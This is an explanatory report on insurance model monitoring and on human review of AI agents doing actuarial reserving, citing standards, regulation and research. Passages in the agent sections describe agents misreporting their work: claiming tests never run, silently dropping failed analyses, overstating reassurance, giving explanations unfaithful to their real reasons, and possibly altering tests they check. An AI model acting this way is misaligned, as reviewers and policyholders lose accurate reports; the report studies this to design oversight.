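The actuary had little reason to act in the third month, since a gap of 1.3 standard deviations is common. After a year, a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about once in 90 times. That is still not proof, because in a report on 20 groups, at least one will be this far out by chance about one year in five. Real claims also vary more than the Poisson assumption allows, because one icy week can cause hundreds of accidents. The actuary should therefore look for a cause.

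The insurer would have missed this error if it had relied on the range in its approval criteria, which allowed an A/E of 0.85 to 1.15 for a group of this size. That range was reasonable for claims costs, which vary more than the number of claims. For 1,000 claims counted by number, two standard deviations either side of 1.00 gives a range of 0.94 to 1.06, and the group's A/E of 0.92 is outside it.

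An error in this direction is also easy to ignore. Young drivers are paying too much, so the insurer makes more money on those who stay, and the finance department will not complain. The actuary could recommend an overlay, a manual adjustment to the model's output, which might cut the expected cost for young drivers by 8% while the developers look for the cause. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for large US banks, lists overlays as a possible response when a model stops performing as expected. Overlays are quick to apply, but someone should set an end date for each one, or the insurer may accumulate them and lose track of what the model itself would charge.

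### Drift and the stability index

Since claims arrive slowly, insurers also watch for changes in their mix of customers. Brauer, Menzel and Wüthrich (2025), in *Model Monitoring*, distinguish two kinds of drift in insurance pricing. In virtual drift, the mix of customers changes, as it would with an influx of young drivers, but the expected claims of each type of customer stay the same. In real concept drift, the expected claims of the same type of customer change. The compulsory telematics box caused concept drift because young drivers with a box became a worse risk on average.

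Virtual drift does no harm if the model is accurate for every type of customer. But Brauer and colleagues point out that accuracy falls if the business grows in an area where the model was already weak.

The usual measure of a changing mix is the population stability index. An analyst divides customers into groups and compares each group's share of the book now with its share when the developers built the model:

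index = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Every term is zero or positive, so changes in different groups can't cancel out. By convention, no action is needed for a value below 0.1, someone should investigate a value from 0.1 to 0.25, and the model may need rebuilding if the value is above 0.25.

Suppose young drivers go from 5% to 10% of the motor book. With two groups, young drivers and everyone else, the calculation is:

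(0.10 − 0.05) × ln(0.10 ÷ 0.05) + (0.90 − 0.95) × ln(0.90 ÷ 0.95) = 0.035 + 0.003 = 0.037 (after rounding)

The number of young drivers has doubled, but the index is still well below the first alert level of 0.1. Young drivers would have to make up about 14% of the book before the index passed that level. If the GBM had still been underpricing them by £120 each, the extra 10,000 drivers would have cost the insurer £1.2 million a year without triggering an alert.

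The result also depends on which customers the analyst includes. Suppose half of all young drivers had a telematics box before the insurer made it compulsory. Across the whole book, the share of customers with a box rose from 2.5% to 5%, which gives an index of only 0.018. Among young drivers alone, it rose from 50% to 100%, which gives about 0.35 even without counting the group that has no box. That group has to be left out because its share is now zero and ln(0) is undefined. An analyst who calculated the index separately for young drivers would have had an alert in early 2024, long before the change showed up in the claims.

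The alert levels have little theory behind them. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace them to a 1994 example by Lewis, a writer on credit scoring. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that people use them without considering how often the levels will raise false alarms or miss real changes.

Potgieter and colleagues measured this by simulation. With 50 customers in ten groups and no real change in the population, the index still reached 0.25 about 24% of the time. With 500 customers and a moderate real change, it reached 0.25 only 0.03% of the time. The second result is less of a problem than it appears, because the simulated change had a true index of 0.1, so an accurate estimate should rarely reach 0.25. The first result is still a valid criticism, and it matters to an insurer that monitors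 small groups such as owners of classic cars.

On a large book, a standard significance test can flag shifts that are too small to matter for pricing. With 200,000 policies, a move from 5.0% to 5.1% young drivers would count as statistically significant. Potgieter and colleagues propose that the firm first decide how large a shift it can tolerate in any group, then test whether the real shift is larger than that. Their examples come from bank lending, but the idea works just as well in insurance.

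### Choosing and revisiting the thresholds

People have to choose these thresholds, because the right level depends on how much an error would cost and how much time the firm can spend on false alarms. The motor insurer might start from the loss it is prepared to risk. If young drivers' share of the book rises by two percentage points, the insurer has 4,000 more of them, and a pricing error of £120 on each would cost £480,000 a year. If the insurer considers that too much, it should set the threshold below two points.

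The firm also has to revisit its thresholds, because they may no longer be suitable when the book changes. If the number of young drivers doubles, the GBM will predict about 2,000 claims from them, and chance variation will be smaller as a proportion of that total. Two standard deviations would then give an A/E range of about 0.955 to 1.045. An actuary who kept the old limit of 0.94 would miss errors that the larger number of claims would make detectable.

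An annual review of the thresholds is probably enough when conditions are stable, with an extra review after any incident that triggered no alert. The model owner can propose changes, but risk management should approve them, because an owner who is tired of explaining alerts could otherwise raise a threshold to avoid them.

### Incidents and complaints

Some faults need to be caught before the monthly report. Suppose that one Saturday the vehicle data supplier starts sending engine sizes in litres instead of cubic centimetres. A 1,600cc car arrives as 1.6, and the GBM prices it as if it had the smallest engine. The average price drops by £90.

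The insurer sells or renews about 550 policies a day, so it loses about £50,000 for each day the fault lasts. That is roughly £100,000 over a weekend and £1.5 million over a month. A program should alert the duty manager within minutes, since the average engine size has fallen a thousandfold. She then has two hours to decide whether to switch to the GLM. She needs the authority to do this alone, because the approval committee will not meet on a Saturday night.

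A rollback, which is a return to an earlier model or version, works only if the older model is ready to run. The GLM in the example uses the car's insurance group and not its engine size, so the faulty data does not affect it. A fallback that used engine size would have been just as wrong as the GBM. The insurer should practise the switch once or twice a year, because people otherwise tend to discover such dependencies during an emergency.

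Complaints reveal errors that automatic checks miss. A customer might ask why her renewal price went up by 45%, and the complaint handler might find that an updated postcode file has put her new housing estate in the wrong area. The handler can correct her price immediately. An actuary should then find out how many other customers the file affected, because most of them will have paid without asking. The IAA calls this kind of correction redress, and stresses that people must be able to step in and put right the harm an AI system causes. EIOPA also expects insurers to have complaint and redress procedures for customers affected by AI-driven decisions, according to GRC Report's *EIOPA Lays Out AI Governance Expectations for Insurance Sector*.

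However, complaints are a biased sample of errors. Customers who pay too little are unlikely to complain, and those who get too high a quote on a comparison site usually buy from another insurer. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that prices are right.

### Changes and retraining

When monitoring shows that the GBM has become less accurate, the insurer can recalibrate it or refit it. Recalibrating keeps the model and adjusts the overall level of its predictions. For example, if repair costs have risen by 6% for everyone, the insurer can raise every prediction by 6%. Refitting means training the model again on newer data, which is necessary when the model no longer ranks customers correctly.

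To help with this choice, Brauer and colleagues first test whether the model still ranks risks correctly, then whether its predictions match claims across the whole book and at each price level. Among all the policies the model prices at £500, for instance, claims should average £500. This second test is useful but might have missed the problem with young drivers. If the model charges young drivers too little and older drivers in the same price band too much, the errors can cancel out, so the insurer still needs A/E ratios by age.

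Developers may overlook that refitting a model can change individual prices a lot, especially for types of customer who are rare in the data. Many inputs are correlated, so a refitted model may give more weight to vehicle age and less to mileage while predicting about equally well overall. The validator should price the whole book with the old and refitted models and compare the results. If the average price is unchanged but 6,000 customers would see a change of more than 20%, she should read some of those cases and ask what caused the change.

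Brauer and colleagues say that, partly for this reason, insurers often update models on a fixed schedule, such as every one or two years. They criticise this because firms spend time on models that still work and react slowly when the market changes. In 2009, Berry and colleagues hoped that monitoring would let actuaries stop reviewing on a schedule and concentrate on models that had broken. But scheduled reviews also catch problems the monitoring was not designed to find. Setting a maximum interval between reviews, and reviewing sooner if monitoring raises an alert, seems better than relying on either schedules or alerts alone.

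Automatic retraining needs more care, because approval applies to a particular version of a model. If the insurer lifted its ban and let the GBM retrain every month, a validator who checked every version would do nothing else all year, because each validation takes four weeks. If nobody checked the new versions, the committee would have approved the retraining process, but nobody would have examined the model in use.

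The insurer therefore needs a rule for when the validator and the committee must approve the model again. In a letter published with OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, the regulator responds to firms that asked how approval could work for a model that is always changing. It tells them to set their own criteria for when such a model has materially changed. The motor insurer might require new approval if any of these is true:

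1. The average price for any group of 10,000 or more policies has moved by over 3% since the last approval.
2. More than 1% of customers would see their price change by over 20% from the approved version.
3. The developers have added an input, changed a data source or altered the training settings.
4. Twelve months have passed since the last approval.

The comparison has to be with the last approved version, not last month's. If the price for young drivers rose by 1% every month, no single step would reach the 3% limit, but after a year the price would be 12.7% higher. A program can check the first two conditions before each release and keep the old version running if the new one fails.

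A motor insurer probably gains little from monthly retraining, because one more month adds less than 2% to five years of data. The International Actuarial Association suggests retraining annually or less often, depending on the model's risk, how often new data arrives and whether regulations have changed.

Vendors also change their models, sometimes with little notice. Some firms asked OSFI for a grace period to validate vendors' updates after starting to use them. OSFI declined, but it lets firms have an exceptions policy that permits limited and specific uses before validation is complete. An insurer could use such a policy to try a vendor's new version on a few hundred quotes a day while the validator finishes testing it.

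### Retirement

The committee that approved the GBM should also decide when to retire it, because its developers may be reluctant to give up on it and its owner may not want to admit that it has failed. The committee might consider retirement if there are three breaches in a year, if underwriters override a large share of the prices they see, or if a new model is clearly better.

The insurer in the example allows three months for this. For the first two months, the new model calculates a price for every quote in the background while the GBM still sets the actual price, and a pricing actuary investigates the largest differences. OSFI considers such parallel runs an effective way to move from one model to another.

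Someone also has to find out who else uses the GBM. A reserving actuary may use its expected claims as a starting estimate for recent accidents, on which the insurer has paid little so far. If the pricing team switches the model off without telling her, she may keep using figures from its last run. OSFI expects firms to warn everyone affected and to watch for such effects afterwards.

The insurer should keep the retired model and its records, as OSFI also expects. A customer may dispute a price long after the sale, and the insurer will need the old model to explain how it set the price. The old model can also serve as a fallback, but someone has to keep adjusting it for inflation. If claims costs rise by 6% a year and nobody updates the model, its prices will be about 11% too low after two years.

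## What changes when an AI agent does the analysis?

When an AI agent does the analysis, it makes choices that an actuary used to make, so someone has to review those choices as well as the calculations. The pricing model in the earlier example only turned a driver's details into an expected cost, and people chose its data, tests and limits. An agent could take a one-line instruction to estimate the reserve for motor injury claims, make all of those choices itself, and return a finished report within minutes.

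### A reserving exercise from data to report

Suppose an insurer gives an agent this task at the end of 2025. The agent works through seven steps, each with a judgement point, where the method does not determine the answer and the agent has to choose.

| Step | What the agent calculates | Judgement point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Load the claims data | Totals to compare with the accounts | Is an unusual month an error or a real change? |
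| 2. Group the claims | Payments by accident year | Which claims are similar enough to analyse together? |
| 3. Project the payments | Growth from each year to the next | Which past years should count? |
| 4. Allow for very late payments | The effect of the allowance | How large should the allowance be? |
| 5. Try a second method | An estimate that starts from expected claims | How much weight should each method get? |
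| 6. Compare with last quarter | The change in the reserve | What caused the change? |
| 7. Draft the report | Nothing new | What should it mention, and how confident should it sound? |

Step 3 uses the chain-ladder method, which assumes that payments on recent accidents will grow as payments on older ones did. The insurer had paid £36.1 million on accidents from 2022 to 2024 by the end of the year in which each happened, and £57.7 million by the end of the following year. The growth factor for the second year is therefore 57.7 ÷ 36.1 = 1.6. The same calculation gives 1.25 for the third year and 1.04 for the fourth. Accidents from 2025 still have all three years of growth to come, so their combined factor is 1.6 × 1.25 × 1.04 = 2.08.

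| Accident year | Paid so far | Factor to end of fourth year | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £22m | 1.00 | £22.0m |
| 2023 | £26m | 1.04 | £27.0m |
| 2024 | £20m | 1.30 | £26.0m |
| 2025 | £12m | 2.08 | £25.0m |
| Total | £80m | | £100.0m |

Some injury claims take longer than four years to settle, and this data contains no fifth year. In step 4, the agent allows for very late payments by multiplying the total by a tail factor. Two reasonable choices give these reserves:

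£100m × 1.02 − £80m = £22m

£100m × 1.05 − £80m = £25m

The second reserve is about 14% higher, and choosing it would cut the year's profit before tax by £3 million. The data aren't enough to choose between the two reserves. Payments grew by 4% in the fourth year. The tail factor is about 1.02 if that growth rate shrinks by two thirds in each later year, and about 1.05 if it shrinks by 45% a year.

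An auditor who reruns either calculation will get the same reserve to the penny, but won't learn whether the agent chose the right factor. Someone has to review that choice. For the 2022 accidents, a factor of 1.02 implies that the insurer has £0.44 million left to pay, and 1.05 implies £1.1 million. If the claims handlers' estimates for open 2022 claims add up to £0.9 million, 1.02 looks too low. Handlers can be wrong too, but this check takes a few minutes and uses evidence that the chain-ladder calculation did not.

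The choice of method in step 5 can also matter. The Bornhuetter–Ferguson method adds the payments so far to the unpaid share of the insurer's original estimate of total claims. For 2025, the factors imply that about 52% of payments are still to come. If the pricing team had expected claims of £28 million, the estimate would be £12m + £14.5m = £26.5m, roughly £1.5 million more than the chain-ladder figure. An actuary might prefer this method for a recent year, when a few early payments can distort the chain-ladder projection.

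### What agents already do in actuarial work

Botchey (*Who Signs the Opinion?*) believes that insurers already use agents that return finished technical work, but the published evidence is limited. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes the use of such agents in actuarial risk modelling as "largely unexplored".

The best-documented case is fairly narrow. In *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025), five agents translated reserving programs from R into Python. One agent analysed the old code, another translated it, two ran and tested the result, and the last wrote a report. When a test failed, the translation agent received the error message and tried again, up to five times.

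The researchers ran the system ten times each on a 198-line chain-ladder program and a harder 265-line program that fits a GLM and simulates a range of possible reserves. Every run eventually passed all its tests, although one run of the harder program needed four retries. The wording and structure of the code varied between runs, but the chain-ladder results were identical each time. The researchers had written the tests in advance and kept the expected answers from the translation agent, so it could not pass by copying them.

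This is good evidence that agents can carry out a fixed calculation reliably. It is much weaker evidence about their judgement, because the original program already contained every choice and so supplied the right answers. Nobody could write a similar test for the tail factor, because its correct value might not be known for ten years. The data was also synthetic, and *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* warns that translated code can pass its tests and still contain errors in parts the tests do not cover.

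Other uses help actuaries without replacing their judgement. Daniel Ramsay, an actuary at the consultancy WTW, has worked on an agent that helps people build and debug cashflow models. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) suggests that agents could draft explanations of reserve movements, or flag assumptions that differ from those in earlier memos. It warns that the explanations may give the wrong cause when data is sparse. In the paper's example, an agent might attribute a rise in the 2025 reserve to inflation when one serious accident caused most of it.

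Errors can also pass from one step to the next. If an agent in step 1 mistakes £2 million of genuine payments for duplicates and deletes them, every later calculation will use incomplete data, even if the arithmetic is correct. A reviewer who starts with the finished report may never see the deletion.

### Assumptions that hold for colleagues

A senior actuary who relies on a junior colleague's reserving work usually asks questions about it and looks for the mistakes that juniors tend to make. Botchey argues that this kind of review depends on three assumptions about the person who did the work, and that all three fail, at least partly, for an AI agent.

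1. Interrogability: a colleague can explain why they chose 1.02, and the explanation reflects their real reason. An agent's explanation is newly generated text that may have little connection with how it arrived at 1.02.
2. Error legibility: the reviewer recognises a colleague's errors, such as a misapplied method or an optimistic tail factor, because they had the same training. An agent may instead describe, quite confidently, a test that it never ran.
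3. Normative alignment: a colleague has the same professional duties as the reviewer, so the reviewer can presume good faith. An agent has no duties, and any apparent honesty is a result of its design.

*Actuarial Judgment Elevated* (2026), in the US Society of Actuaries' magazine *The Actuary*, notes that a professional body can sanction the actuary who signs but not an algorithm. This matters even before anything goes wrong, because a junior who is unsure about a tail factor has a career reason to mention it, while an agent will flag a doubtful factor only if someone has designed it to.

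AI agents and human analysts differ less than the list suggests. People also invent reasons for choices they made by instinct, and a reviewer who sees the same agent's work every quarter may learn which mistakes it tends to make. But a software update can suddenly change those mistakes, which rarely happens with a colleague.

### Three conditions and five levels

Botchey proposes three conditions for a meaningful signature on an agent's work. The proposal is conceptual, has not been peer reviewed, and reports no systematic findings. It covers only general insurance reserving. Botchey also builds AI tools for actuaries, and rules based on the framework could favour tools designed to fit it.

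The first condition is reproducibility. Someone must be able to reproduce every number in the opinion from identified data and fixed code, without using the agent. The second is traceability, which means the reviewer can find where each important judgement entered the work, whether through an instruction, a setting, a feature of the data or a decision the agent recorded. The third is contestability. The reviewer must have the time, tools and expertise to challenge a judgement and replace it before issuing the opinion, and the change must carry through to the final report.

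In the example, both tail factors meet the first condition. Traceability is more useful here, because the record might show that 1.02 was a default that nobody had looked at for three years. To test contestability, the actuary could change the factor to 1.05 and see how the report changes. If the reserve rises to £25 million but the text still reads "broadly unchanged", the condition isn't met.

Botchey also suggests giving the agent the same data twice in separate sessions. Where its choices differ, the agent is using discretion, and reviewers should concentrate there. This check is sensible and takes little effort, but agreement between the sessions is weak evidence that the choices are right, because an agent could choose 1.02 every time and still be wrong.

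How much the actuary has to review depends on how much the firm has delegated, which Botchey divides into five levels:

| Level | The system | The actuary |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Computational assistance | Calculates exactly as instructed | Makes every judgement |
| 1. Drafting assistance | Writes text or code under continuous direction | Makes every judgement |
| 2. Supervised analysis | Runs the whole analysis but stops at each judgement point | Decides each one before the work continues |
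| 3. Reviewed autonomy | Makes the judgements and delivers a finished product | Reviews it and can override it before issue |
| 4. Delegated authority | Sends results straight into accounts or filings | Checks periodically or when something unusual happens |

The agent in the example works at Level 3. Botchey would accept Level 3 for a signed opinion if all three conditions hold, but considers Level 4 incompatible with signing any material opinion under current law.

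Firms can easily misjudge their own level. Suppose a system stops at 200 judgement points and suggests an answer at each, and the actuary has an hour to review them. The firm's documents would put this at Level 2, but with 18 seconds for each choice she is mostly clicking "accept", so the system is in practice at Level 3. Botchey recommends comparing the number of choices with the time allowed for them. People also tend to check less carefully when a system is usually right, so the problem gets worse over time.

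A single exercise can mix the levels. An agent might stop for a person to choose the tail factor but decide by itself which past years to include. Giving each judgement point its own level would be more practical than giving one level to the whole system.

### Keeping the language model away from the arithmetic

A language model can produce a plausible reserve without calculating anything. To prevent this, Botchey would separate calculation from language. The language model chooses which analyses to run, proposes factors and drafts the text. Ordinary, fixed code does all the arithmetic, and other software inserts the results into the report, so the language model never types an important number.

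This makes review much easier, since actuaries already know how to validate code. Botchey concludes that once a firm has validated the code, nobody needs to review the calculations on each run. That seems right for the arithmetic, but someone still has to check the data every time.

Each run should also leave an execution record, which the reviewer examines instead of relying on the agent's account of its work. In Botchey's design, it contains:

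- a fingerprint of the data, meaning a short code that changes if anyone alters the file
- the versions of the calculation code and the language model
- every decision the agent made, in order, with the values it proposed
- any override, with both the original value and its replacement
- the calculated results.

The fingerprint proves which file the agent used but can't show whether that file was complete. Since vendors can change a language model without notice, *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* recommends fixing the version and repeating the tests after any change. If a record runs to several thousand entries, it is too long to read, so software needs to pull out the ten or twenty judgements that could noticeably change the reserve.

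The text of the report can still contain errors when calculation is kept separate from language. Botchey names three typical failures. The first is "confident interpolation", in which the report describes a result that nobody calculated. For instance, the agent might write that late payments have been stable without having tested this. Software can block any statement about a quantity that has no calculated result.

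The second is "silent scope reduction", in which an analysis fails and the report leaves it out. In the example, the Bornhuetter–Ferguson estimate might fail because the expected claims for 2023 are missing. The report would then present only the chain-ladder result, and the reader would not know that the agent had tried a second method. Botchey's remedy is a compulsory list of every analysis the agent attempted, showing whether each one worked. Without this list, silent scope reduction may be the hardest of the three failures to notice, because the report contains no wrong statement.

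The third failure is "unearned reassurance", in which the report describes reserves as "comfortably adequate" when the calculations support only a weaker claim. The firm can tie such phrases to numerical thresholds, but someone has to choose those thresholds. Botchey identified all three failures from experience building these tools and from research on language models, but has not measured how often they occur.

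### Can a reviewer rely on the agent's explanation?

A reviewer who doubts the 1.02 will naturally ask the agent why it chose that number. Botchey argues that the answer should carry "zero evidentiary weight". Research on language models supports much, but not all, of this rule.

The best-known evidence comes from experiments in which researchers influence a model's answer and then check whether its explanation mentions the influence. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes one by Turpin and colleagues, who reordered the options in questions to favour a particular answer. Two early models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, often picked the favoured option but never mentioned the order in their explanations. They gave detailed reasoning for the favoured answer even when it was wrong.

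Newer models that write out long reasoning before answering have a similar problem. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases where these models denied seeing a hint in the question that they had demonstrably used. Models also sometimes reach the right answer despite a mistake in their written steps, which suggests that the answer did not come from those steps.

Other findings are more favourable. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), two studies from 2025 found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports research in which models depended more on their written steps when the problem required more computation or when developers had trained them for reasoning, but it still calls faithfulness a "highly unstable transparency signal". *Lie to Me* (2026) also says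 that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

This is not very reassuring for tail factors. A model may well need its written steps to solve a long problem, but in a reserving system the code does the long calculations. The model can choose a tail factor without calculating anything, by writing "1.02" immediately and justifying it afterwards. Its explanation may therefore be least reliable for the choices that most need review. This is an inference from experiments that used general questions and maths problems, not reserves.

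An insurer could run a version of the experiment on its own agent. It could put last year's report, with a tail factor of 1.02, in the agent's folder and run the exercise 20 times, then change the factor to 1.05 and run it 20 more times. If the agent's choices follow the old report but it cites only the payment data in its explanations, the insurer knows not to trust those explanations. If the agent cites last year's factor, that is mildly encouraging, at least for this one influence.

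Botchey's rule is sound as a standard for sign-off, since an actuary should not accept 1.02 just because the agent gave a convincing reason for it. But a reviewer who ignored the explanation would lose useful information. If the agent writes that 1.02 fits the handlers' estimates for open claims, she can add up those estimates to check. If it mentions that it could not open the file for 2023, she should look into it. But she can't assume that all the files opened if the agent doesn't mention a problem.

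### Supervising agents by limits and exceptions

Reviewing every important judgement takes time, and saving time is much of the appeal of agents. The alternative is to limit what an agent may do and have people review only the exceptions. The consultancy Datos Insights (2026) believes that insurers have moved from asking whether a person should approve a decision to asking what boundaries an agent needs. Botchey cites a similar article, *Draw the line* (June 2026), from the British magazine The Actuary, as an example of commentary that treats delegation as the core problem.

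The argument against having people review every output is strongest when volumes are high. The Tribune's *Companies adopting agentic AI risk choosing easier-to-approve tools over more capable ones* quotes the Actuaries Institute as saying that, for agents dealing with customers, "human review of every interaction would defeat the purpose". The Institute recommends stronger monitoring and statistical controls instead. Reserving for a signed opinion involves far fewer figures, and LIMRA, an industry research association, lists reserve setting among the high-stakes, irreversible decisions that people should keep making for the foreseeable future.

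*The Agentic Model Office* (Ramsay, 2025), a thought experiment published by the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, sets out a fuller design for supervising agents in this way. A manager agent divides the work among other agents and refers it to a person when it reaches a set threshold. High-impact changes need human approval, and the system logs every action so that people can replay it. Ramsay thought the models of September 2025 were not yet good enough for firms to safely delegate significant tasks to them. Models have improved since, but a better model would still have only four years of data for choosing between 1.02 and 1.05.

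One of Ramsay's examples shows how human review can shrink without anyone intending it. A regulator tightens its interest rate stresses, and a risk manager uploads the document. One agent updates the requirements, a second changes the model's code and a third examines the test results. If the manager agent finds no issues, it approves the changes, runs the model and passes the results to another agent, which drafts a paper. A person reviews the paper at the tenth and last step.

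The paper is at Level 3 by Botchey's test, but the change to the model is closer to Level 4 because nobody reviews it before the system uses it. This unreviewed change also seems to conflict with Ramsay's own principle that material actions need human approval. The agent that examines the test results may alter the tests, so an error in the new code and a weakened test could both go undetected. The code translation experiment avoided this by keeping the tests out of the agents' control.

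Limits also miss errors that are small in each class of business. Suppose an insurer has 40 small classes, each with projected claims of £5 million, and an actuary reviews a class only if its reserve moves by more than £100,000. If the agent sets every tail factor 0.01 too low, each reserve is £50,000 short and no class is reviewed, but the total shortfall is £2 million. If several actuaries divided the classes among them, they would probably make errors in both directions, whereas a single agent is more likely to make the same mistake in every class. The insurer therefore needs a limit on the total movement as well.

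The two approaches can be combined. For a class with £5 million of projected claims, the difference between tail factors of 1.02 and 1.05 is £150,000. If the actuary has examined that range and would sign off on either end, she can let the agent choose within it and honestly adopt the result. She would also have to check the total, since the choices across 40 such classes could change it by £6 million. For the £100 million motor class, the same range makes a difference of £3 million, so she should choose the factor herself.

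## What do actuarial standards and the law require?

Actuarial standards and insurance law require insurers to have competent people who understand a model, can intervene in it and take responsibility for its results, but almost never specify how much review those people must do.

A document's force depends on who issued it. A regulator can fine an insurer that breaks the law, and a professional body can discipline an actuary who ignores a binding standard. Supervisors' expectations have less formal force, though a firm that disregards them can expect closer supervision, and educational papers are not binding at all. People often cite all four together, which makes the rules look stricter than they are.

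### What actuaries' own standards require

Many national standards follow ISAP 1, the International Actuarial Association's general standard, whose current version dates from 2018. The association's *Due Process for International Standards of Actuarial Practice* (2025) repeats that the international standards are "not binding on any actuary".

Where a national body has adopted ISAP 1, the standard covers every model that supports a decision, even a simple spreadsheet, whether or not anyone would call it AI. Actuaries should be satisfied that someone has identified the model's risks, validated it and documented it, and that controls prevent unauthorised changes and let the firm reverse any change. The wording "be satisfied" allows an actuary to use a colleague's tests, but actuaries should understand the model and its limitations themselves. Each time they use its results, they should consider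 whether to repeat some or all of the validation.

Nearly all these duties are worded with "should", which is stronger here than in ordinary speech. Unless such a duty conflicts with the law or a professional code, an actuary may depart from it only if following it would give an inappropriate or misleading result, and has to disclose the departure and the reason.

The standard is much looser about the amount of review. Governance should be proportionate to the risk that users draw a wrong conclusion from the model. For peer review, the actuary considers "to what extent, if at all" someone independent should check a report, so an actuary who considers this and reasonably decides on no peer review has complied.

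*Exposure Draft of Proposed Revisions to International Standard of Actuarial Practice 1* (Martin, 2025) gave the growing use of AI as one reason for the revision now under way. Niittuinperä (2026), in *Matkakertomus 10*, a Finnish actuary's report on the association's May meetings, describes two additions in the final draft that matter for AI. The actuary would have to assess whether a model contains inappropriate bias, and repeat validation and testing for adaptive models, whose data updates automatically. Under the second addition, the motor insurer in the earlier example could not rely on a single validation if its GBM retrained itself every month.

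The association hopes to adopt the revision in Tokyo in November 2026, so the 2018 text is still current. The standards committee left out further proposals from the association's AI task force because they were too detailed for a standard, though some may appear in an explanatory note. Niittuinperä also reports that a new or heavily revised standard takes two to three years after someone identifies the need, which is about as long as insurers have been using AI agents.

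In the United States, Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56 (ASOP 56) has bound actuaries since October 2020 when they design, select, change, use or evaluate models of any type. An actuary who presents a model's results should understand the model's basic operation, main sensitivities and known weaknesses. The Actuarial Standards Board's *2025 Annual Report* does not list ASOP 56 among the standards under revision, although it leaves nine projects unnamed. The board has approved a proposal to revise ASOP 43, which covers estimates of unpaid claims, so reserving actuaries may see changes there first.

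UK actuaries must follow TAS 100, the general technical standard of the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), in technical work such as pricing and reserving. The current version has applied since July 2023. It requires models to be fit for purpose, with sufficient controls and testing, and requires actuaries to understand and explain the models' limitations. In October 2024 the FRC added examples about AI to the guidance that accompanies the standard, which illustrate the existing duties without adding new ones. The examples cover bias, understanding and communication, governance, and stability, according to FM magazine's *FRC issues AI guidance; IAASB increases commitment to technology*.

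Canada may go further. In its *Review of the Standards of Practice* (2026), published on 26 May, the Canadian Institute of Actuaries says it is considering changes to its standards for the use of AI and asks for comments. The process is at an early stage, and the standards have not changed yet.

The IAA framework on AI governance states at the start that it sets no requirements, "notwithstanding any language in the paper" that might suggest otherwise. An insurer can use its advice on validation or model owners, but an auditor would be wrong to criticise the insurer for breaching it.

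### Relying on someone else's work

In the reserving example, an AI agent chose a tail factor of 1.02. The rules about reliance determine whether the actuary who signs the report can disclaim responsibility for that choice.

ISAP 1 lets an actuary use information that another party prepared. She can take responsibility for the information, or name its source and disclaim responsibility. If she disclaims responsibility, she should describe how far she relied on the information, look for evident shortcomings in it and, where practicable, check that it is reasonable and consistent. If she chose the source, she should consider its qualifications, competence, integrity and objectivity.

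These rules cover data, other professionals' opinions and supporting analysis, but not assumptions or methodology. The actuary could therefore use them to disclaim responsibility for a claims extract from the IT department, but not for the tail factor. Under other paragraphs, if a client or another party prescribes an assumption that the actuary is unwilling to support, the report should identify that party and explain why it set the assumption instead of her. Without this disclosure, readers will assume that she took responsibility for the assumption. An actuary who signs a report containing the agent's tail factor of 1.02 without comment has therefore adopted it, even if she never noticed it.

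It seems more natural to treat the agent as a model she uses than to name it as the other party, because questions about integrity and professional qualifications make little sense for software. In that case, she should understand the agent and be satisfied with its validation. The 2018 text doesn't settle the matter, and Botchey, as noted earlier, doubts that rules written for colleagues work for agents at all.

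According to Niittuinperä, the association's standards committee discussed in May whether an actuary could rely on a future human-level AI as a third party, and whether such an AI could be a third party at all. The chair started from the position that a person, company, state or other body able to make contracts and bear liability must answer for any work the AI does. If that applies to a human-level AI, it surely applies to today's agents.

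ASOP 56 has a separate rule for models built by others. A US actuary who can't find out much about a vendor's model should disclose the extent of the reliance and make a reasonable attempt to understand the model's purpose, general operation, main sensitivities, strengths and limitations. This binding standard is more lenient than the association's optional educational paper on testing, which warns about models that nobody can understand. The paper's more cautious approach is better for an opaque model that sets millions of pounds of premiums, because telling readers that the actuary has a limited understanding of the model doesn't improve that understanding.

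### The EU AI Act and life and health pricing

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets the most detailed legal requirements for human oversight that affect insurers, but they apply to only some of insurers' models. As EIOPA explains, the Act classes as high-risk any AI system used for risk assessment and pricing of individuals in life and health insurance. This covers a GBM that prices term life cover, but not one that prices motor cover with the same software.

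Reserving and capital models also fall outside the list, even though an error in a capital model could endanger every policyholder at once. The Act is mainly about harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and leaves insurers' solvency to insurance law.

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. It then lists what the overseers must be able to do. Suppose a French insurer uses a GBM to price term life cover, and the model proposes charging a 45-year-old with diabetes 80% more than the standard price:

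| The overseer must be able to | For the life insurer, this could mean |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies | The underwriter knows that the training data contained few people with diabetes, and sees a weekly chart of proposed prices |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking | Her training includes past cases where the model was wrong |
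| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether the 80% applies to the expected claims or to the whole premium |
| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | She can change the 80% to 40%, and the quotation software accepts her figure |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | A manager can move all applications to manual underwriting |

The Act requires oversight measures to be "commensurate" with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. It doesn't require a person to review every application, so the life insurer could let the model price most healthy applicants without individual review, as long as someone monitors the system and can step in. That person might still miss a wrong price, and the Act sets no target for how many errors they must catch.

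Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An insurer that builds its own pricing model is both provider and deployer, so it has to meet both sets of duties. If it buys the model, the vendor has to build in the means of oversight, and the insurer has to find the people. The lack of an override function would make oversight difficult for the insurer, so it should ask the vendor about this before signing the contract.

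The Act exempts some listed systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task, but never those that profile individuals. Pricing a person's life cover from their health and habits almost always involves profiling, so few insurers will be able to use this exemption.

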